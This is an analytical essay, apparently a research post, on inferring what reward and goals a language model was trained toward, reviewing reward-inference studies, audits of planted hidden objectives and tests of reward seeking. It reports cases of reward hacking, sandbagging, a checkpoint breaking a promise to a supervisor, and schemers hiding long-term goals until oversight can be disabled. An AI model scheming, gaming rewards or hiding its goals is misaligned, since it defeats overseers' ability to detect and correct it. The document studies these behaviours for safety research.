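Sampling in stages can reduce the problem. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri et al., 2026) does this for AI agents, which act over many steps and whose weights the user often cannot access. The method runs several copies of an unmodified agent in parallel. At certain steps it drops the copies that look unpromising and duplicates the promising ones, so the sample gradually shifts towards π*. A separate network, trained on trial runs, predicts the reward still to come. If its predictions were exact, the weighted sample would converge on π* as the number of copies grew. The method is approximate because Hwang and colleagues train the network to predict the average future reward rather than the exponential average that the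 theory requires.

They tested the method on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game, to get better agents rather than to audit them. It consistently beat agents that were only prompted, and with enough computing power at test time it also beat GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. An auditor could run the same procedure with a candidate reward in place of the task's reward and see how the agent behaved. But the auditor would have to draw at random from the weighted sample. Keeping only the best-scoring run is enough for someone who wants the task done, but it would overstate how strongly the best policy pursues the reward.

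### Learning a reward from pairs of responses

The log ratio requires probabilities from both models, and it gives one number for each response rather than a rule that a person could examine. An investigator who can only sample from the two models can learn a rule instead. Suppose that somebody shuffles two responses to the same prompt, A and B, one from the target model and one from the reference model. If the target model is the best policy for R, Bayes' rule gives

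P(A came from the target) = 1 / (1 + e^−((R(A) − R(B))/β))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the rewards divided by β. A network that learns to predict which response came from the target model therefore produces scores that estimate R/β, up to the term that depends only on the prompt.

In the flattery example, when exactly one of the two responses flatters, it comes from the target model about 88 per cent of the time, which matches the formula for a difference of 2. When both flatter or neither does, the reward doesn't distinguish them and the network has to guess. Over all pairs, even the true reward would identify the target's response only 68 per cent of the time. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the inferred reward is poor or that the two models are hard to tell apart.

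Three groups have used language models to infer rewards from paired text. Each group chose its own training reward so that it could compare the inferred reward with the real one.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) tested two Pythia language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The training reward was a toxicity classifier. The researchers inferred the reward with a maximum-margin method, which fits a reward that scores the fine-tuned model's text above the original model's text by at least a set amount, with a heavier penalty when the original model's text scores higher. They froze the base model and trained only one layer on top of it for 60 passes, each using 50 toxic and 50 harmless sentences. The inferred rewards sorted sentences into toxic and harmless with an accuracy of 84.15 per cent for the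 smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger.

Those figures measure how well the inferred rewards match the dataset's toxicity labels, not how well they match the true reward. Both inferred rewards matched the labels better than the true reward did, so they must disagree with it on some sentences and are imperfect copies of it, even though they detect toxicity better. The demonstrations were also ideal ones, apparently labelled sentences from the dataset used in place of the models' own outputs. An analysis of the smaller model's errors on the test set found that its reward correctly classified only 50 per cent of toxic sentences but 99.2 per cent of harmless ones, which would give about 75 per cent accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each.

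When Joselowitz and colleagues used demonstrations from a training run that had gone badly, the accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Toxicity scores before and after that run were nearly identical for most samples, and if reinforcement learning hardly changed a model, its outputs contain very little information about the reward.

Bou and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from a response. The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero. They processed the pairs in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They worked with six models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, plus an 8-billion-parameter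 Llama.

For the toxicity reward, the inferred reward identified the fine-tuned model's response in 75.2 per cent of pairs with the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 77.3 per cent with the larger one. The chance that the inferred reward scored a random harmless text above a random toxic one rose from 0.83 to 0.92. Bou and colleagues repeated the test with a reward for helpfulness. Accuracy was 72.5 per cent with the smaller model and 72.9 per cent with the larger one, and the chance of ranking a pair of texts correctly stayed at 0.70. Greater scale helped much less with helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity. It is hard to say how good 75 per cent is without knowing how often the true reward would have picked the right response from the same pairs.

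An investigator can use a distribution over rewards to see where not to rely on the inferred reward. Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. Detection based on the spread of the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier alone.

They also argue, less convincingly, that the narrowing of the distribution is evidence that ambiguity about the reward is going away. A distribution of this kind narrows as pairs accumulate, even if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features and so is not among the candidates. With five rounds of inference instead of one, the distribution was far narrower, but accuracy fell from 76.0 to 75.2 per cent.

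In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) generally used the largest models. They trained Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters) separately against each of five public reward models, with three seeds for each. Their contrastive method mixes one response from the fine-tuned model with four from the original, and uses about 50,000 contrasting pairs to train a separate 98-million-parameter network to identify the fine-tuned model's response.

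They report a correlation of 0.89 between the inferred and true rewards, and in one place say it was at least 0.89 in every configuration, but their detailed results are a little lower. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both rewards put responses in the same order, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across the five reward models, averaging 0.865. The two rewards ranked pairs of responses the same way in 83.8 to 87.8 per cent of cases. Similar experiments with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B gave rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.89. Unlike accuracy on toxicity labels, these results compare the inferred reward directly with the training reward, and they are the best evidence of the three that a model's behaviour can reveal the reward it was trained on.

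Inferring the reward from the model's outputs does not require a list of candidates in advance. Beigi and colleagues broke the inferred reward down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a small number of active features. In a model trained with a bias towards length, they found 22 features behind the inflated scores, which fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists. An investigator running simulations would have had to think of those habits first. But the breakdown needed about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so someone had to know roughly what was wrong with the model.

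### Retraining on the inferred reward

All three groups then trained new models on the rewards they had inferred. This retraining check superficially resembles a training-run simulation.

Joselowitz and colleagues measured the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts, over 15 seeds.

| Training | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
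| True reward | 6.7% ± 0.4 | 22.2% ± 1.2 |
| Inferred reward, good demonstrations | 6.2% ± 1.0 | 22.3% ± 0.6 |
| Inferred reward, poor demonstrations | 16.5% ± 3.2 | 23.6% ± 0.5 |

Training the smaller model on the good inferred reward nearly halved its toxicity, as training on the true reward had. The close match for the larger model is less informative, because the true reward lowered its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points and almost any mild reward could have had a similar effect.

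Bou and colleagues retrained the 1-billion-parameter Llama on the average reward from each of the five rounds and repeated this over five runs. The reward from any round after the first reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward had. With the first round's reward, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", which earned a high inferred reward but were not acceptable answers. This failure appeared only when a model could exploit the reward during training, and a test on existing pairs of responses might never have revealed it.

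Beigi and colleagues retrained under the same settings as the original run and asked GPT-4 to choose between the retrained and original models' outputs. The retrained models won 45.8 to 49.2 per cent of the comparisons. The average, 48.0 per cent, is within the claimed 2 per cent of an even split, but not every reward model came that close. Beigi and colleagues also compared their method with simpler ways of copying the target model.

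| Model | Divergence from target | True reward | Win rate against target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Trained to imitate the target's outputs | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on the inferred reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Trained with DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Target model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Retraining recovered 94 per cent of the original improvement in true reward, but closed only about half the distance to the target model as measured by divergence. The divergences are presumably averages per token, since a divergence of 0.0458 over whole responses would be too small to explain how often the original model lost. If so, the retrained model would still differ from the target by nearly 5 nats over a 200-token response. GPT-4 can judge two models equally good even when they behave differently, so a win rate near 50 per cent does not establish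 that their behaviour matches.

DPO did slightly better without producing a separate reward. Beigi and colleagues expected this because DPO fits the policy directly, and they value their own method for producing a reward that people can analyse. But DPO's result also means that reproducing the target's behaviour is weak evidence for the particular reward used.

The algebra gives a stronger reason for caution. Suppose that an investigator infers a reward equal to β · log(π_target/π_ref) and then trains on it with the same β until the policy is optimal. Substituting that reward into the formula for the best policy gives

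π_ref · (π_target/π_ref) = π_target

In the ideal case, the retraining check cannot fail, because the retrained model would match the target exactly even if the target had learned everything by imitation and no reward had ever existed. A successful check shows that the investigator estimated the difference between the two models well and that the new training run worked. To get evidence that the inferred reward resembles the training reward, the investigator has to compare the two rewards directly, which the three groups could do because they had chosen the training reward.

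A candidate reward that somebody proposes independently, such as one for agreeing with the user, has no such guarantee. Training on it could easily produce a model unlike the target, so a match would be more informative. Bou and colleagues' method can also fail because it restricts the reward to weighted sums of fixed features, and in the first round the reward did fail.

The proposed test would compare rival candidate rewards for a model whose true reward the investigators do not know. None of the three retraining checks did this, and a non-exhaustive search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that does. The closest evidence is that retraining exposed two bad rewards, one from the first round of Bou and colleagues' experiment and one from poor demonstrations in Joselowitz and colleagues'. This makes it plausible that training runs could eliminate wrong candidates, but both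 rewards were failed estimates of the true reward rather than serious competing explanations.

### When training stops short of the best policy

Supporters of simulation can accept all the algebra and still object that it describes π*, the policy that maximizes the objective, which real training may never reach.

Many training runs stop before the model reaches the best policy. Suppose the best policy would flatter in 45 per cent of its answers, but the developer stops when the share has risen from 10 to 25 per cent. The odds have tripled, so the formula gives a bonus of β log 3, or about 1.1β, but the real bonus is about 2β. If the formula underestimated the bonus for every habit by the same proportion, the investigator would still learn the relative sizes of the bonuses.

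But habits develop at different speeds. Suppose that the reference model flatters in 10 per cent of its answers, corrects the user tactfully in 0.1 per cent, and corrects the user bluntly in the rest. The true reward is 2β higher for flattery than for a blunt correction, and 4β higher for tact. Training samples flattery often enough to reinforce it and raises it to 45 per cent, but it almost never samples a tactful correction, so tact stays at 0.1 per cent. The formula then gives flattery the correct bonus of 2β but tact only 0.5β, which reverses their order. Reweighting by the true reward would also mislead, because it would predict more tact than the target model has, and the mismatch would count against that reward.

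The training algorithm can add other distortions. All three studies' target models were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which usually clips its updates to discourage changing a response's probability beyond a set limit in one step. Clipping does not change which policy is best, but it can slow convergence to that policy, which matters if the run is short. Bou and colleagues also used a control that holds the policy's divergence near a chosen target. When such a control adjusts β during training, there is no single β to put into the formula.

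The formula does not apply without a KL penalty. The best policy then puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. A developer who leaves out the penalty will normally stop training before that point, and the finished model depends on the path that training took. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a threshold, which might suggest that the formula still works roughly in such cases. But it also reports that runs with a penalty obtained more of the reward they were trained on at the same divergence. Since the best policy obtains the most reward possible at its divergence, the runs without a penalty must have fallen short of the best policy.

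How far short today's models fall is not well established, and there seem to be no direct measurements from 2025 or 2026. Beigi and colleagues' results provide an indirect measurement. Their contrastive network estimates the log ratio between the target and reference models whether or not training reached the best policy, so its correlation with the true reward is also a rough measure of how well the formula held in their runs. The ordinary correlation averaged 0.885, so the true reward accounts for about 78 per cent of the variation in the estimate. Doubling the amount of data or the size of the network hardly improved the agreement. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the term that depends only on the prompt, and some from training that did not reach π*. The formula seems to be a fair approximation for 7-billion-parameter models trained in a controlled setting.

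A small demonstration by Joselowitz and colleagues points to a larger gap. They fine-tuned the smaller Pythia model to complete sentences with an adjective, then rewarded it for adjectives on a harmless list and penalised it for those on a toxic list. Every harmless adjective earned the same reward on average, so the best policy under a KL penalty would have kept their relative frequencies and used all of them more. Before this training, the model produced 217 harmless adjectives in 500 completions, 50 of them distinct. Afterwards it produced 499, only 31 of them distinct. The model had come to favour some harmless adjectives that earned no more reward than the others, and the log ratio would show a preference for them. The experiment is tiny, and its description mentions a bonus for variety but no KL penalty, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

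Hwang and colleagues' sampling method outperforms GRPO, but it improves with extra computing power at test time, and they keep only the best of several attempts. The comparison therefore does not measure how far a trained policy is from π*, or show that ordinary training falls well short of the achievable reward.

A developer could measure the shortfall from its own training records. Korbak and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence throughout training, and note that their Bayesian account does not yet explain this. A simple case produces the same curve. If the rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain in average reward at a given divergence is

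σ · √(2 · KL)

With σ = 1 and a divergence of 8 nats, the largest possible gain is 4. A run with a gain of 3 has reached three quarters of that limit, and an investigator should be wary of reading its log ratios as rewards.

Outsiders who do not know the training reward can make the same calculation with a candidate reward. If the target model's gain under the candidate is close to the limit, the candidate is consistent with the formula. A gain far below the limit could mean that the candidate is wrong, or that it is right but training fell short. To tell these apart, the investigator can train a proxy on the candidate and see whether its gain falls short in the same way.

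## The case that a matching reward does not show the model's goal

In the best case, proxies trained on a reward for agreement match the target model on every behavioural statistic, and no other candidate reward matches nearly as well. A sceptic could still doubt that the target model wants to agree with people. An untested reward might produce the same behaviour. And even if training did reward agreement, the resulting model could have any of several goals.

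### Different rewards, the same behaviour

The formula for the best policy leaves the reward partly ambiguous even for single responses, because behaviour determines the reward only relative to β and up to a term that depends on the prompt. The ambiguity is much greater for an agent that acts over several steps.

Suppose an agent that answers factual questions can either answer at once or look up a source first. Under standard discounting, a point earned one step later is worth only 0.9 of a point now. The agent's actions can be scored in two ways.

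| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 6 | 6 |
| Looking up a source | 0 | 9 |
| Answering after looking it up | 10 | 0 |
| Discounted total for answering at once | 6 | 6 |
| Discounted total for looking it up first | 9 | 9 |

Looking up a source first is the best policy under both rewards, and by the same margin. But if each reward were taken as a description of the agent's goal, reward A would mean that the agent looks things up in order to give a good answer, while reward B would mean that it values looking things up and places no value on the answer.

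Reward B comes from reward A by a change called potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s the agent can be in, with zero for states that end the task. It then adds the discounted potential of the next state s′ and subtracts the potential of the current one:

R_B(s, a, s′) = R_A(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action and γ is the discount, 0.9 in the example. The state after looking up a source has a potential of 10, and all other states have zero. Along any route, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every route. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this holds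 however the environment responds to actions and wherever the agent starts.

Potential shaping hardly obscures the goal of a chatbot that writes one response and gets one score. The response ends the task, so only the prompt's potential remains, and it shifts the scores of all responses to that prompt equally. In a coding task with hundreds of steps, potential shaping can move the reward from the finished program to almost any earlier stage.

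Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains when an observer has unlimited data from a finite environment. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour learns which actions are best and little else. In the example, the reward for answering at once could fall from 6 to −1,000 or rise to 8.9, and an optimal agent would still look up a source. Noisily optimal behaviour reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how much reward it loses. Potential shaping still leaves this behaviour unchanged, and so does moving reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. These results assume that the agent follows the stated rule, whether optimal or noisily optimal. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement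 Learning*, analyse how far the agent can depart from the rule before the inferred reward is wrong.

Moving reward between outcomes can reverse what a reward appears to favour without changing the behaviour it produces in training. Suppose a coding agent can submit a patch, which passes the tests half the time, or ask for help, which always earns 4 points. One reward gives 10 points for a pass and none for a failure, and another gives none for a pass and 10 for a failure. Submitting earns 5 points on average under either, so both rewards produce an agent that submits. If the tasks then become easier and patches pass 90 per cent of the time, submitting earns an average of 9 points under the first reward but only 1 under the second, so an agent optimal for the second reward would now ask for help.

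Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the environment changes, a reward that perfectly explained the old behaviour can have any values in the situations that changed. The theorem requires that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, as a reward for passing tests does. A simulation confined to the original tasks could not distinguish between the two rewards for the coding agent. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining evidence from several environments.

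Proxies from unfinished runs could still distinguish rewards that the algebra treats as identical, provided that the simulated runs stop at the same stage as the real one. The equivalences apply to fully optimised policies, which practical algorithms may not reach, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. For example, reward B gives its points one step earlier than reward A, so a short run on B might teach the agent to look things up sooner.

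Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour would not be enough to identify its goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist looks for a goal and a belief about the environment that together make this behaviour optimal. Every system has at least one such combination, though it may be trivial. If the supposed goal will come about whatever the system does, any behaviour is optimal. There are usually many combinations. A flattering model, for example, might want users' approval and believe that users like flattery, or want high marks and believe that graders like it.

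### One reward, different goals

The best-known example of a goal that differs from the training reward dates from 2022, before most of the work on language models. An agent played a video game called CoinRun and earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, according to *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* (2026), which credits the example to Langosco and colleagues and to Shah and colleagues. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

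A training-run simulation of this agent would have been misleading. Fresh agents trained to collect the coin would also have run to the right, so the true reward would have matched the agent's behavior. A reward for reaching the end of the level would have matched it too. Neither match would have shown what the agent would do if the coin were in the middle of the level.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that we should not in general expect an agent to want the reward that trained it. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it is probably computing things about rubbish and bins, so those computations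 grow stronger. Computations about reward grow stronger only if they were already influencing what the robot did.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies the reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching the place that contains the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it.

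Turner later added a note limiting the argument to a family of methods that includes PPO, which the reward-inference studies used. One complication he mentions for language models is that training on many different tasks could favour thoughts about reward, which help with every task, over habits that help with only one. Another is that he had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, whose pretraining text includes a great deal about rewards and grading.

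In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) offer a framework that includes Turner's view and its main rivals. In this framework, an AI's actions result from computations inside the network called cognitive patterns. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. They call a pattern a motivation to seek X if it favours whatever actions the AI expects to bring about X.

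Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. Three sorts of motivation could earn the maximum:

- Fitness-seekers want the reward itself, or something else closely tied to gaining influence through training.
- Schemers want something that lies beyond training, such as long-term power, and earn reward so that developers will deploy them.
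- Kludges are patchworks of narrower drives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reward model elsewhere, that together produce top-scoring behaviour.

What the developers intended is usually not among them, because a flawed grader gives extra reward for some things that they did not want.

Since behaviour in training does not distinguish between these motivations, Mallen and Shlegeris use priors to judge which are more likely. Schemers are more likely because many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, but less likely because reasoning about how high reward serves a distant goal takes time. A single general motivation may also take fewer parameters to represent than a collection of specific ones. Mallen and Shlegeris do not quantify these considerations, and they warn that the framework will predict poorly if the outcome depends heavily on the order in which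 a model learns things.

A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), stresses that motivations that produce the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment. It adds that the framework leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motivations and the cultural processes that might change those motivations after deployment. A simulation that stops at the end of training would also miss any later changes.

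### Audits of a model with a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective to test whether other people could discover it. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways that the designers of the reward did not intend. To plant it, they used synthetic documents to instil beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the model then acted on those beliefs. Teams that did not know the objective investigated the model with auditing tools. *AuditBench* (2026), a later benchmark for such methods, reports that three of the four teams detected it.

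A training-run simulation might not have helped the teams, because it requires a list of candidate objectives, and coming up with the right candidate was the task they had to solve. The model's behaviour also depended on what it had learned from the documents. A proxy that had not been trained on them would have lacked the information about what reward models supposedly prefer, so even the right objective might not have reproduced the model's behaviour.

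An investigator could have listed the model's odd habits and trained a proxy with a direct reward for each one. That proxy might have matched the target model closely without having any goal involving reward models. The two would have behaved differently only after learning of a new reward-model preference. Simulation would have been more useful after a team had identified the objective, to check that the supposed training reliably produces a model like the target.

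Later work has replaced the human teams with autonomous agents, which makes these audits easier to repeat. *AuditBench* extends the approach to a range of hidden behaviours and training methods. Its models must also resist direct questioning, because a model that readily admits its behaviour is a poor stand-in for one that conceals it. *AuditBench* describes another exercise, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A training-run simulation usually compares only outputs, so it faces the same difficulty.

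### Choosing prompts that separate the goals

Defenders of simulation can reply that repeated runs show which goals a reward tends to produce. Suppose an investigator trains 20 proxies on the same reward, and 15 end up seeking the user's approval while 5 seek high marks. If the real training resembled the simulated training, the target model probably seeks approval.

However, to count the goals, the investigator needs a test that tells them apart, and could give that test directly to the target model. The proxies are still useful for developing the test. The investigator can compare proxies with different goals to look for prompts that make them behave differently, then use proxies with deliberately planted goals to check whether the test gives the right answer. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* calls for this kind of evidence and says that most existing studies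 of models' personas do not distinguish between competing explanations of their motives.

A prompt is informative if the competing goals predict different responses to it. Suppose that two goals are equally likely, and that proxies with these goals flatter in shares q₁ and q₂ of their responses to a prompt. The information that one response from the target model is expected to provide is

I = H((q₁ + q₂)/2) − (H(q₁) + H(q₂))/2

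where H(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q) measures in bits how unpredictable a response is. On an everyday prompt where the shares are 80 and 78 per cent, one response provides about 0.0004 bits. On a prompt where they are 15 and 85 per cent, it provides about 0.39 bits, roughly 900 times as much. Thousands of ordinary conversations can therefore leave open a question that a few well-chosen prompts would come close to settling.

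A test can distinguish a model that wants to please the user from one that wants to please the grader only if the user's request conflicts with what the grader rewards. For example, a user could ask for blunt criticism of a poem while a note in the prompt says that an automated grader gives higher marks for praise. Such conflicts sometimes show which one the model favors. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a version of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, for a random odd number, and it replied with 4 when the prompt included a note about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

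But a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test. In another transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. From the response alone, the model would have seemed to want to please the user, although its reasoning was about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs instead of its prompt. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents describing what different parties wanted. Their first attempts changed only one party's preference, and the results were hard to interpret. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

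The solution was to train two copies of the model on opposite accounts of a disagreement. For flattery, one copy would learn that graders reward it and users dislike it, and the other would learn the reverse. The three possible goals of the flattering model would then produce different results.

| What the model pursues | Graders reward flattery, users dislike it | Users like flattery, graders penalise it |
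|---|---|---|
| The user's approval | Flatters less | Keeps flattering |
| High marks | Keeps flattering | Flatters less |
| Nothing, it has only a habit | Keeps flattering | Keeps flattering |

Højmark and colleagues measure the difference between the two copies by the gap in log-odds:

Δ = logit(p₁) − logit(p₂), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p₁ is the share of responses that show the behaviour when graders reward it, and p₂ is the share when they reward the opposite. A positive gap means the model's behaviour shifts towards what the graders reward. Log-odds allow a fair comparison between behaviours that are already very common or very rare and those that are not.

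To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The tests used coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where the model had no strong reason to prefer either option. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, it indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to how that version was trained, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. That may be right, but it leaves the validation weakest for distinguishing between the user and the grader.

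They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to complete the work. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

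| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint also followed the grader's preferences on coding style more than the early one did. The two checkpoints differed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or EU law, so the later model had not simply become more likely to follow whatever the documents described.

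These results count against a strong reading of Turner's argument, since prolonged reinforcement learning appears to have made this model more sensitive to its grader's preferences. They less clearly refute what he wrote, because the model started from pretraining, which he had not analysed, and this sensitivity is not quite the same as preferring reward to a completed task. The trend also comes from a single training run.

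An investigator simulating a training run could give the proxies and a copy of the target model the same opposing sets of documents and compare how their behaviour changes. This would test much more than whether they match on ordinary prompts. If neither changed, however, the result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked, and they acknowledge that a null result on a new model could mean that it does not care about the grader or that the method failed.

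### Goals that differ only where nobody can test

Some goals lead to different behaviour only in situations that a tester cannot create. One model might want high marks for their own sake, while another wants long-term power and earns high marks so that it will be deployed. The difference might appear only when the second model has a real chance to disable human oversight permanently. No responsible tester would provide such a chance, and a fake one would work only if the model believed it was real.

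Bayes' rule makes the problem precise. For goals G₁ and G₂ and test results D,

P(G₁ | D) / P(G₂ | D) = [P(G₁) / P(G₂)] × [P(D | G₁) / P(D | G₂)]

If both goals would lead to the same responses to every prompt a tester can use, the last ratio equals 1 however many prompts there are, and the results don't change how likely the investigator should think each goal is.

More simulated runs could in principle give a better estimate of the starting odds. If 3 in 20 proxies came to seek power, that would be a useful estimate for the target model. But the power-seeking proxies would also give the same responses as the others, so the investigator could not count them. The reply that worked for user and grader therefore does not work here if it relies on behaviour alone.

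Other tests may identify some of these cases. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that wants reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants influence after training will decline, to avoid revealing its goal. A model that wants what its developers intended will also decline, so the test can't distinguish the most worrying case from the best one.

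Synthetic documents could test more situations, including ones that nobody could safely create. The documents in the o3 experiments varied what the grader and the opposing party prefer, but not whether graders have any influence over the model. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure does not distinguish wanting a grader's approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means. Documents saying that graders have permanently lost all influence over the model might separate the two, since a model that wanted approval only as a means would no longer have a reason to seek it. But this only works if the model believes the documents. In the discussion under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of its authors somewhat expects fake documents to stop working on more capable models.

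Investigators can also look inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes between environments that are easier and harder to exploit. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Investigators can gather this kind of evidence without waiting for the critical situation to arise, but they need to know what a given goal looks like inside a network. Proxies with planted goals could provide examples if planted goals resemble those that develop on their own, but Højmark and colleagues suspect that the preferences they planted were superficial.

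## How much the test costs

An investigator may train proxies to rank candidate rewards or to develop prompts that separate goals. Either way, each proxy takes a training run, and the runs multiply:

total cost = candidates × settings × seeds × cost per run

The settings are the values of β, the learning rate and so on that the investigator has to try because the real ones are unknown.

The cost of one run depends mainly on the number of parameters in the proxy, N, and the number of tokens it writes during training, T. For each token, a network multiplies every parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes about 2N operations. The proxy does this once to write the token, and the reference model does it once more to supply the probability that the KL penalty needs. Training on the token takes about 6N operations: 2N to process it again and 4N to work out how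 a small change in each parameter would affect the objective. Altogether

cost per run ≈ (2N + 2N + 6N) × T = 10NT

This is a low estimate. PPO usually trains several times on the same responses, and each extra pass adds 6N per token. A grader model as large as the proxy adds another 2N. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters used for each token.

### A worked case

If a proxy with 8 billion parameters is trained for 500 steps and generates 512 responses of 500 tokens each per step, it generates 128 million tokens in total. The run therefore takes 10 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.28 × 10⁸), or about 10¹⁹, operations. Testing the finished proxy on 10,000 responses of the same length adds less than 1 per cent.

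Testing ten candidate rewards with five seeds at each of three values of β takes 150 runs, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations in total. A surrogate search that called the simulator 200 times, as the one in Navigation World did, would take a third more computation.

A proxy closer to a frontier model might have 25 times as many parameters and generate 100 times as many tokens. The 150 runs would then take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of what the research institute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train its 2023 model GPT-4.

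An H100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers usually train with, and well-organised training achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. At this rate one small run takes about 7 GPU-hours, though real runs take longer, mostly because of the time spent generating text.

A GPU can process all of a response's tokens together during training, because they are already known, but it has to generate them one at a time. For each token it generates, it reads all 8 billion parameters from memory, which takes an H100 about 5 milliseconds. The chip could perform about 5 × 10¹² operations in that time, but a token needs only 1.6 × 10¹⁰, so more than 99 per cent of its computing capacity goes unused. Generating hundreds of responses at once uses more of that capacity, because each read of the parameters is used for all of them. But the GPU must also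 read a stored record of each response's earlier tokens, which grows with the response's length, and one long response may delay the whole batch.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, typically used 80 GPUs for a run, 64 to generate responses and 16 to train on them. Their method had no KL penalty, so there was no reference model to run. Generation used four fifths of the GPUs, though by the formula it accounted for only a quarter of the operations.

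Their figures also allow a rough estimate of overall efficiency. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps took about 1,500 GPU-hours, with 768 responses per step and a limit of about 14,000 tokens per response. Even if every response had reached that limit, each GB200 GPU would have performed only about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or roughly 5 per cent of its nominal speed. The table applies both rates to the worked case.

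| | Small proxies | Large proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 200 billion |
| Tokens written per run | 128 million | 12.8 billion |
| Operations for 150 runs | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| H100-hours at 40 per cent of nominal speed | 1,100 | 2.7 million |
| H100-hours at 5 per cent of nominal speed | 8,500 | 21 million |

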